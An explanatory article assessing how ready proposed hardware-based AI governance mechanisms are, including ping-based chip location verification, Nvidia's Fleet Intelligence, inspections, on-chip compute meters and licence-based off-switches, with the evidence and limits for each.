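# Overstated readiness of proposed AI governance mechanisms

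## What does it mean to say that an AI governance mechanism is ready?

An AI governance mechanism is a technical or procedural tool for checking or enforcing a rule about artificial intelligence (AI). Some mechanisms are ordinary administrative work, such as an inspector counting the chips in a data centre or a cloud company checking a customer's identity before renting out its computers. Others exist mainly as designs, such as a circuit that would count a chip's calculations and halt the chip once its licence ran out. Legislators who want to write a mechanism into law need to know whether it works, and most of them have to rely on what others tell them. Supporters can describe a design or a small prototype as if it could go into service next year, while companies that would have to pay for the mechanism can call it impossible on equally thin evidence.

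### Why proposals turn to chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers call this processing power "compute", and many proposals for governing AI start from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, gives three properties that make compute easier to govern than training data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable because training needs physical sites that use a lot of power. It is excludable because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer, whereas anyone who holds a data set or a finished model can copy the file. It is quantifiable because regulators can count the arithmetic operations in a training run and use the total as a rough proxy for what the model can do.

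The supply of chips is also concentrated. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 per cent in 2023. Governments that can influence a handful of factories can therefore influence nearly every buyer.

Some rules already depend on how much compute is used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. Ansari points out that in both cases regulators relied on the developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. One proposed remedy is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are governance mechanisms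 that are built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or that rely on the chip's security features.

Not everyone accepts that controlling chips will remain an effective way to govern AI. Developers can reach a given level of performance with less compute each year, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. If that method keeps improving, a large training run would not have to be in one conspicuous building. Ansari takes this objection seriously and treats chip-based governance as an option with a limited life, which adds to the pressure to say that a mechanism is available now.

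### Export controls and diversion

The most developed rules on AI chips are US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces them, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later. Exporters need a licence to send hardware above set performance thresholds to restricted destinations. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face separate restrictions. Licensing policy changes over time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the government was allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case.

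After a licensed sale, an exported chip can be diverted, meaning moved to a place or user its licence does not allow. Ansari observes that the controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries and verifying who ends up using a chip, but provide no means of doing either. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

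Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a corresponding bill in the House. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported advanced AI chips are, such as location tracking or regular inventories, so that officials could detect smuggled ones. In early December 2026 the Act was still before Congress. Faisal reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures.

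### How research reaches lawmakers

Claims about what chips can do reach Congress in preprints, think tank reports and policy briefs. A preprint, such as Ansari's survey, is a research paper posted online before other specialists have reviewed it for a journal. A think tank is an institute that researches and argues about policy, and its reports usually end in recommendations. A policy brief covers similar material in a few pages for officials with little time. Outside engineers may be asked to check any of these documents, but no rule requires it.

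After publication, authors meet congressional staff, testify at hearings and talk to journalists, and trade associations write to committees. In July 2025, for example, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation on tracking.

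Other exchanges leave no document. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could implement the Act's safeguards. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so outsiders have only Foster's recollection as evidence.

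Cost estimates can spread this way too. Transformer repeated an estimate from Grunewald's institute that checking chips' locations would take 100 to 500 new servers around the world, at roughly $25,000 a year each. The CSIS report, which is much more sceptical of the Act, gives the same number of servers and a total cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which works out to the same $25,000 per server. A legislative aide who read both might think the estimate had two independent sources, when it appears to have one.

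Claims about what a mechanism can do can reach foreign governments as well as legislators. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. CSIS traces the allegation to claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

### The five parts of a readiness claim

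Calling a mechanism ready means claiming that it can do a specific job, against specific opponents, at a specific scale, by a specific date. The claim also needs evidence. In practice, speakers leave out most of these details and say that a technology "exists" or "is available", and listeners assume the rest.

A mechanism's job is what it establishes when it works. "Tracking a chip" may mean showing that it is not in China, identifying the building it is in, or finding out who is using it, and a method that can do the first may be useless for the last. According to CSIS, critics of the Chip Security Act argue that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and that its location would be the same either way.

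Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers by what they can do. Commercial firms trying to avoid costs or reporting duties will mostly alter software or disguise their workloads. Well-funded criminal or private groups can attack the chip itself, for instance by disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be far too expensive, and Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw at the factory. So a claim that a chip is "tamper-proof" means little unless it specifies the tier. Against states, Ansari would settle for attacks leaving traces that an inspector can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting cheating after the fact.

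Scale covers the number of chips, sites and countries, and the people needed to act on what the mechanism reports. The date can be when the first unit works, when production starts, or when most chips in use have the feature, and these may be years apart. Some opponents of the Act called its original six-month deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Transformer also reported an estimate from Grunewald's institute that makers could put tracking features already in the chips into use in as little as six months. Both figures could be right because they describe different work.

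Evidence that a mechanism is ready ranges from a calculation on paper, through a laboratory prototype and a field trial, to years of routine use. It also matters who ran the test and whether anyone tried to defeat the mechanism during it.

A claim that a mechanism is ready can go well beyond the evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company designs an electronic seal for the doors of server cabinets, the metal frames that hold AI chips in a data centre. The seal sends a signed message whenever somebody moves the cabinet. The designers test twelve seals in a university machine room for four weeks. Staff move cabinets forty times, and the seals detect every move but also raise six false alarms. Legislators then read in a policy brief that "field-proven seals can detect the movement of server cabinets by smugglers in data centres worldwide, and could be in place within six months".

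The brief is correct that the seals detect a moved cabinet. The trial went well and the brief invented no results, but its claim of readiness fails on opponent, scale, date and evidence. The university's staff were not trying to hide anything, whereas a smuggler could cut the cable that carries the seal's messages before wheeling the cabinet out. The trial produced six false alarms in 48 seal-weeks. At that rate, 200,000 cabinets would produce 25,000 false alarms a week, more than any inspectorate could follow up. The only factory that can make the seal's sensor needs fourteen months to begin production. The evidence for "field-proven" is a month-long trial in one room, which the designers ran themselves with willing helpers.

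### Overstatement in both directions

A speaker overstates a mechanism's readiness when they claim more, on at least one of the five parts, than the evidence available at the time supports. They overstate its infeasibility when they claim that it cannot do a job, or cannot do it against a given opponent, at a given scale or by a given date, and the evidence available at the time does not support so firm a conclusion. Neither definition depends on the speaker's motive.

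Both definitions depend on what was known when a claim was made, because honest forecasts also fail. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system for counting computation on the chip, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. If the work took fifteen years, the forecast would be wrong, but it would not be an overstatement as long as the range fairly reflected what engineers knew and whoever repeated it kept the range and the extra four years. Somebody who shortened it to "available in 18 months" would be overstating it, whatever happened later. Similarly, if the seal company found a faster factory and met its six-month date, the brief would still have been an overstatement, because its writers did not have enough grounds for that date.

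Short public statements are often too incomplete to judge. When the Chip Security Act appeared in May 2025, lawmakers said that the technology to implement it existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". As quoted by Newsroom America, neither statement specifies which opponent the technology must withstand or at what scale it must work. One working chip on a laboratory bench could make the lawmakers' statement true. Almost no outcome would disprove "potentially infeasible", though "untested" is a factual claim that anyone can check against the record of trials.

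### A four-point scale of maturity

Ansari's survey rates each mechanism on a four-level scale adapted from the technology readiness levels (TRLs) that engineers use. TRLs run from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in operation.

| Rating | TRL | Ansari's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering effort but no fundamental research |
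| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but without working prototypes |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way of building it |

The scale is a response to other writing on the subject, which Ansari thinks hides differences in maturity "by describing all proposals at a uniform level of abstraction". Policy papers mention on-chip meters, kill switches and secure processing environments without assessing whether engineers can build them, at what cost, how soon and against whom. A reader who finds an inspection programme and an unbuilt circuit in the same list cannot tell that the circuit may be years behind.

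Ansari partly blames overstated readiness on a literature written "almost entirely" by policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists who do not engage with the engineering in detail. That seems too sweeping, because Ansari's own survey draws on a circuit design specified down to the number of transistors and on earlier work that rates the technological readiness of several mechanisms. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that such assessments exist but policy proposals often leave them out.

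One weakness of the scale is that its top rating, "currently deployable", covers both a functional prototype and a product in daily use. The invented seal might well qualify. The ratings also depend on what developers have chosen to publish, because they record the most advanced state documented in the literature for each mechanism, or the more cautious view where sources disagree. A single rating also can't show whether a mechanism works against people trying to defeat it. Ansari addresses this in some cases by giving two ratings. For example, software that recognises AI training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Ansari rates it currently deployable where customers cooperate but only near-term where they may disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

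## How well does checking a chip's location work today?

Location verification means confirming that an exported chip is where its licence says it is. An inspector can do this in person, but the debate over the Chip Security Act centres on a remote method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet, times the reply and calculates how far away the chip could be. The physics is sound, and network engineers have long used similar timing to locate ordinary computers. There is much less evidence from AI chips. It consists of one demonstration without published figures, two small studies on rented chips, and press reports of a private demonstration by Nvidia. No public account describes a trial in which the chip's holder tried to disguise its location.

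### The steps of a location check

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne compared ways of locating a chip. They advised against relying on satellite positioning alone, because cheap equipment can imitate its signals. Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the signals also often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Brass and Aarne preferred ping-based location verification, which measures how long one computer takes to answer a short message, or "ping", from another. A check has five steps.

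1. Before the chip goes on sale, its manufacturer stores a secret key in it. The key is a long number with which the chip can sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against a matching public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce one.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge contains a random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
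3. The chip signs the challenge and returns it.
4. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of that chip's key produced the reply after the challenge went out.
5. Software converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

An undated and unsigned technical note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can't manage an internet connection themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages. That processor must not be able to sign anything on the GPU's behalf. The note also recommends that each landmark server send around twenty pings and keep the shortest time, which is the closest to the true travel time because congestion and roundabout routes add delay.

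The distance calculation is one line:

d ≤ v·t/2

Here d is the distance from the landmark server to the chip, t is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Since t also includes the time the chip takes to sign the challenge, the calculated limit is always somewhat larger than the true distance.

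### An example from Singapore

Suppose a company has registered a chip at a data centre in Singapore, where there is also a landmark server. The signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, or in Jakarta.

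If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km from the landmark server. That range includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but also all of Thailand and Vietnam, so the check can't establish whether the chip is in China. This server can rule out China only if the round trip takes less than about 20 milliseconds.

Replies from additional landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats combining several uncertain distances into one position as a separate technical problem. Export enforcement can often avoid this problem, because officials mainly want to know whether a chip is outside a forbidden country, and one quick reply from a well-placed server is enough to show that.

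A landmark server must be closer to the chip when a restricted country is nearby. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need to receive a chip's reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Brass and Aarne expected a few landmark servers to be enough for each continent far from restricted countries, but wanted one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

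Real networks are slower than the formula assumes. Brass and Aarne worked through an example using published ping times between cities. Messages between Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km. That is more than twice the real distance, but not far enough to reach China. Messages between Shanghai and Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km. The check would therefore have cleared a chip in Tokyo and flagged one in Shanghai. However, they did not test an AI chip, and the ping times were averages for ordinary data centres.

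Some routes are far worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. For that delay, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. A legal chip with such a connection could still fail every check.

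The unsigned note proposes to reduce this slack by having landmark servers ping each other to measure the normal delays in their region. Distances would then be estimated from a curve that covers about 95 per cent of the distances observed for a given delay. The resulting circles are smaller, but they are not certain to contain the chip, as circles based on the physical limit are, because about one observation in twenty lies outside the curve. The note therefore advises officials to compare readings over hours or days before they suspect anyone.

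### What the result depends on

A slow network, a busy server or a deliberate pause can delay a reply, but no reply can arrive before the signal has had time to travel. Extra delay therefore enlarges the circle and makes a chip seem farther away than it is, not nearer, so an owner who adds delay only makes it harder to confirm the chip's location. For this reason, Brass and Aarne suggest a fixed time limit, after which officials treat the location as unconfirmed. The limit also penalizes honest owners with poor connections, because the landmark server cannot distinguish their late replies from deliberately delayed ones.

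This argument depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Timing sets an upper limit on the distance to whichever device signed the reply. If another device had a copy of the key and signed the reply, the landmark server would measure the distance to that device instead of the chip.

Opinions differ on how safe the key is. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Mulligan that Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where it is "very small and difficult to remove". Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident, observing that Nvidia did not design confidential computing, the security feature that uses these keys, to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Both views can be right, because extracting a key takes specialised laboratory equipment, which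 a shell company in Malaysia is unlikely to own but a state may well have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for better-protected chips, argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than existing hardware allows.

The test also assumes that signals travel at no more than 200 km per millisecond, the limit for glass fibre, but light in a vacuum covers 300 km. No signal could beat a bound based on the higher figure, and the 10-millisecond reply in Singapore would still clear the chip, with a limit of 1,500 km. But the cutoff would drop from 20 milliseconds to about 13, so more chips that are where their owners say they are would fail. After trying the stricter rule on real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought it might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were close by.

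They thought the method would deter companies that fear being caught, probably deter those willing to cheat in secret, and raise costs for everyone else. They did not expect it to stop a determined state. They compared it to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. That is a reasonable case for adopting an imperfect check, but it is a forecast of smugglers' behaviour that nobody has yet tested.

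### Tests on AI chips

In 2025 Transformer reported a successful demonstration of location checking on Nvidia's H100 chips, with servers from Google's commercial cloud acting as landmarks. The demonstration suggests that chips already in data centres can be checked this way and that landmark servers need not be purpose-built. But the article leaves out who ran the demonstration, the number of chips, the distances and the error, and it mentions no attempt to cheat the check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the H100 prototype "rudimentary" and add no figures, so the scale of the demonstration cannot be judged from either account.

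The most detailed numbers come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), in which two engineers in Turkey asked whether a customer who rents a GPU can check its location without the manufacturer's help. They rented five GPUs and reported three location measurements, with very different results.

Alpay and Alpay used a public network of measuring devices around the world to check the location of one of Nvidia's B200 chips. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, 168 gave times that placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The other device recorded an impossibly fast reply, which they attributed to an error in its registered position and discarded. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which the formula converts to 79 km. The times also ruled out all eleven decoy sites elsewhere in the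 world. For an older V100 chip, they could only confirm a location within 270 km of its stated site, because the nearest reliable measuring device was farther away, but they again ruled out all eleven decoys.

The remaining measurement, on a machine in Sofia, was much poorer. Only 30 of 48 reference points gave usable times, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. Precision seems to depend at least as much on the reference points as on the chip, so a good result in one city is weak evidence about another. The device with the wrong registered position also matters, because an enforcement agency would have to be sure where each of its own servers was.

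These measurements also differ from the method that Brass and Aarne proposed. For the B200 and the V100, the timed messages went to an open network port on the host computer, and the GPU didn't sign anything. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, by measuring tiny differences in how quickly its parts could reach memory, and stored both results in one record. Nobody tried to fake a location in these tests. The decoys were points on a map that Alpay and Alpay checked against honest measurements.

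Tee and Happel proposed replacing the key with a "fingerprint", a pattern that arises from small manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to update the same counter and records the order in which they succeed. The landmark server chooses a number that changes the race each time, so an old answer can't be reused. They ran the program 480 times on 24 rented H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip in 98.8 per cent of cases, and the better of two runs did so every time.

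That is a promising result about identity, but Tee and Happel did not measure any distances. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check. A variation of just 1 per cent in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would make the calculated distance uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent. They also want tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport, and several rounds in which experts try to break the scheme.

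Better accuracy figures exist for ordinary computers. The unsigned note cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. These studies support the timing step, because networks carry messages from AI chips like any others. But they can't show how reliably a GPU in a working data centre, behind a firewall and a relaying processor, would sign and return thousands of challenges.

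Estimates of the servers and money needed for a worldwide system have grown. In 2024 Brass and Aarne expected it to need "several dozen" landmark servers at most, and less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years. IAPS later estimated 100 to 500 servers, which would cost millions of dollars every year, and Avellar and Grunewald add a further cost of up to $1 million for the firmware. These costs are still small compared with the revenue from AI chips, but the increase suggests that the 2024 estimate was rough, as Brass and Aarne said at the time.

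### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software would time messages to Nvidia's servers and be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia has not published the number of chips, the distances or the errors from those demonstrations.

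The product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a service Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent tracks power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and the state of the connections between chips. It can't change any settings. Operators use the readings to find overheating or idle machines and to replace failing parts early.

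Fleet Intelligence also performs cryptographic attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message proving its identity and the state of its software. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, the GPU signs them, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. The customer sees a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but can't attest it.

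Location plays a smaller part in Nvidia's new GPU software than some coverage suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the software as able to detect where processors are, though it noted that smugglers could choose not to opt in. Neither Nvidia's launch post nor its *Usage* guide describes a timed exchange with a landmark server. The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", an optional label that records where the customer says a machine is. Customers can enter the label when enrolling a server, and if they don't, the dashboard shows "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's documentation.

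Nvidia may still have the timing feature. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that the company was actively developing one, which would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. For now, Fleet Intelligence is good evidence for one component of a location check. It is well beyond a laboratory prototype, and it shows that recent chips can routinely sign messages about themselves and that a central service can verify those messages.

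Nvidia's monitoring service is poor evidence about enforcement because customers choose to install the agent, can remove a server from the service with one command, and can run the agent offline so that it writes its readings to local files. These options suit a maintenance tool, whose users want it to work, but a smuggler has no reason to enrol. A law could make enrolment compulsory, but Nvidia's experience with willing customers would not show how many unwilling ones would comply, or what officials should conclude when a chip stopped reporting.

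### Chips that cannot answer

Ping-based location verification works only when a chip has power and a network connection. A crated chip in a warehouse can't reply, and smugglers often divert chips during shipping. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method would not detect diversion in transit. It could later reveal that a chip had never come online where it should have.

Some legitimate data centres are also cut off from the public internet, often for security. Others have firewalls that block unexpected messages, so their operators would have to allow messages from the landmark servers. An isolated site could perhaps keep a landmark server on the premises, where its closeness to the chips would make its readings very precise. But someone would have to install that server, protect it and collect its results, which is much of the work that remote checking was supposed to avoid.

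A missing response is therefore hard to interpret. A chip may stop responding because somebody has smuggled it, or because it is switched off, in storage, disconnected or broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 4,500 in every million chips would stop responding each year because of faults alone. The unsigned note proposes requiring owners to report when they resell chips or take them out of service. Investigators would then have fewer unresponsive chips to explain, but they would again be relying on paperwork.

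### Inspections and written statements

Avellar and Grunewald rate ping-based location verification and on-site inspection as highly effective, but they call inspection established and ping-based verification "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Inspectors visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records of what should be there, which works even if the chips are offline. Staff and travel make inspections expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases in which a cheaper check has raised doubts.

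Inspecting a larger sample makes it possible to detect smaller diversions. If a company has diverted a tenth of its chips, a random sample of thirty has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it has diverted one chip in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Large diversions are easy to catch, provided that the records are accurate and the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake.

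Inspectors do not always detect fake equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment actually runs, and suggest confirming this through cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip. The signed reply that makes remote checks possible could therefore also improve inspections, where the accuracy of the timing would not matter.

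Another proposed method would have officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. That deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. The method would work for isolated sites, but it needs a register of who owns each chip and embassy staff who can recognise a counterfeit. No government has tried it for AI chips.

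The cheapest alternative is an ownership attestation, a company's periodic written statement that all its chips are accounted for. A manager signs it, so it is only as reliable as the company's records and honesty. It is unrelated to cryptographic attestation, despite the similar name. The United States already requires something similar of foreign data centres approved in advance under its Validated End User programme, which must keep inventories and report twice a year. Such statements can cover chips in storage and at isolated sites, and if a company lies, prosecutors can use the false statement as evidence. But they detect very little without an audit. Avellar and Grunewald rate even checks of export documents, which draw on records from several companies, as low in effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide who owns a business.

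### The evidence by part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Ping-based location verification | Fleet Intelligence | On-site inspection | Ownership attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Shows that a networked chip is within a calculated distance of a server | Reports health and, on newer chips, identity and firmware; the customer supplies the location | Shows which chips are in a building on one day | Records a company's claim about its chips |
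| Opponent | No public trial against anyone trying to cheat; depends on the key staying secret | Willing customers only | Dummy servers have allegedly stood in for smuggled ones | Depends on honesty unless someone audits it |
| Scale | Published distances for three rented machines; a worldwide system might need 100–500 landmark servers | Available for three generations of chips, with attestation on two | Limited by staff, travel and access | Could cover every chip, including those offline |
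| Date | About a year, in Avellar and Grunewald's estimate | Available since May 2026 | In use now | Similar reports already required of some foreign data centres |
| Evidence | An H100 demonstration without figures; Alpay and Alpay's results, from 44 km to 3,168 km, without signed replies | A commercial product, documented by its maker | Routine use, and at least one alleged deception | No test of accuracy; related document checks rated low |

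## How mature are compute meters, remote disabling and other ambitious chip proposals?

Checking a chip's location can help officials find a smuggled chip, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing or stop it from running. More ambitious designs would count a chip's calculations, disable it when permission runs out, or produce evidence of how a developer trained a model. Many of the components exist, and some are sold commercially. No public account describes a complete system of this kind being built on AI chips and tested against an attacker.

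### Counting a chip's work

On-chip metering uses circuits or firmware to count the computation a chip performs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a licensing system in which a licence sets how much the owner may use the chip, a meter counts that use, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, clock cycles or energy use, though cycles and energy show only how hard the chip worked.

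Nvidia's H100 chip already has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, according to Ansari, who draws on a RAND report. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to make a regulatory meter. However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so a regulator could not rely on them when the chip's owner would benefit from a lower count. Ansari considers this the weakest design against cheating.

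Metering each chip separately also misses the total size of a training run. If a developer spreads a run of 10²⁵ operations evenly over 10,000 chips, each meter records only 10²¹, which any busy chip would reach in time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that a developer could stay under a per-chip cap by splitting one large run into many small ones. The proposed remedy is a chain of digital receipts. Each chip would attach a signed record of its computation to its results, and the next chip would add its own work to the record. An inspector could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the whole run. But every chip involved would need a secure processor to issue receipts, and no AI chip has one built for that purpose.

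### Licences that expire

Regulators can't reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because its new owner can disconnect or shield it. Licensing designs avoid this problem by making the chip stop unless somebody renews its permission. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), the hardware security specialist James Petrie proposed doing this through firmware. A regulator would issue signed digital licences, and the chip would run only while it held a current one. The owner could load a new licence from a storage device, so the method would also work in data centres with no internet connection. Petrie described the simplest version he could devise and called it a "best guess" at how to do it quickly.

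Intel On Demand already sells licences that unlock features of Intel's server processors, which shows that a chip can check a licence and change what it does. RAND's version for AI chips would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. But Intel's customers are mostly businesses that want to stay in good standing with the company, whereas a smuggler has the chip, a strong motive to defeat the licence check and plenty of time to try. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes research on licensing AI chips as "currently nascent".

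Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how an attacker might defeat a firmware-only licence. The attacker loads altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the manufacturer's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass. They add that chips accept only firmware their manufacturer has signed, so a government would need the manufacturer's help to introduce the system.

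In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a sturdier design that spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number and sends it out.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to whoever authorises use, such as a regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it.
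4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data.

A single halted block would spoil the chip's results. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, which is much harder than defeating one check.

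### What the size of the blocks leaves out

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the calculation is:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is barely enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and eavesdropping on the chip's power use. That may be right, but blocks five times as large would still occupy 2.5 per cent of the chip, so the conclusion would barely change.

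The blocks' small area would keep manufacturing costs low, but it doesn't show that the design works. Engineers would have to fit the blocks among circuits that must finish each step within a fixed time, and Petrie accepts that this could complicate the chip's layout. The blocks would also have to be extremely reliable. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of halting by mistake in a year, about 1 per cent of chips would fail for that reason every year. That is roughly double the rate at which the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced faulty GPUs. Petrie expects the techniques that designers use for other chip components to control this risk, but engineers could confirm that only with a manufactured chip.

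Operators of isolated data centres might also object to sending the blocks' random numbers outside. Petrie puts the data at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks each sending a 128-bit number would produce 160 kilobytes. Foreign buyers would want evidence that the finished chip matched the published design and contained no hidden controls. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of checking this and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Petrie himself says that the design needs substantial work from leading chip companies and that new hardware takes years to develop. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

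### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the security in one place instead of spreading it across the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the chip's work and sign statements about it, for example that a training run had stayed below a limit. The developer could show such a statement to a foreign government without revealing the model. The processor could also enforce rules, which the parties to an agreement could change by jointly approving an update.

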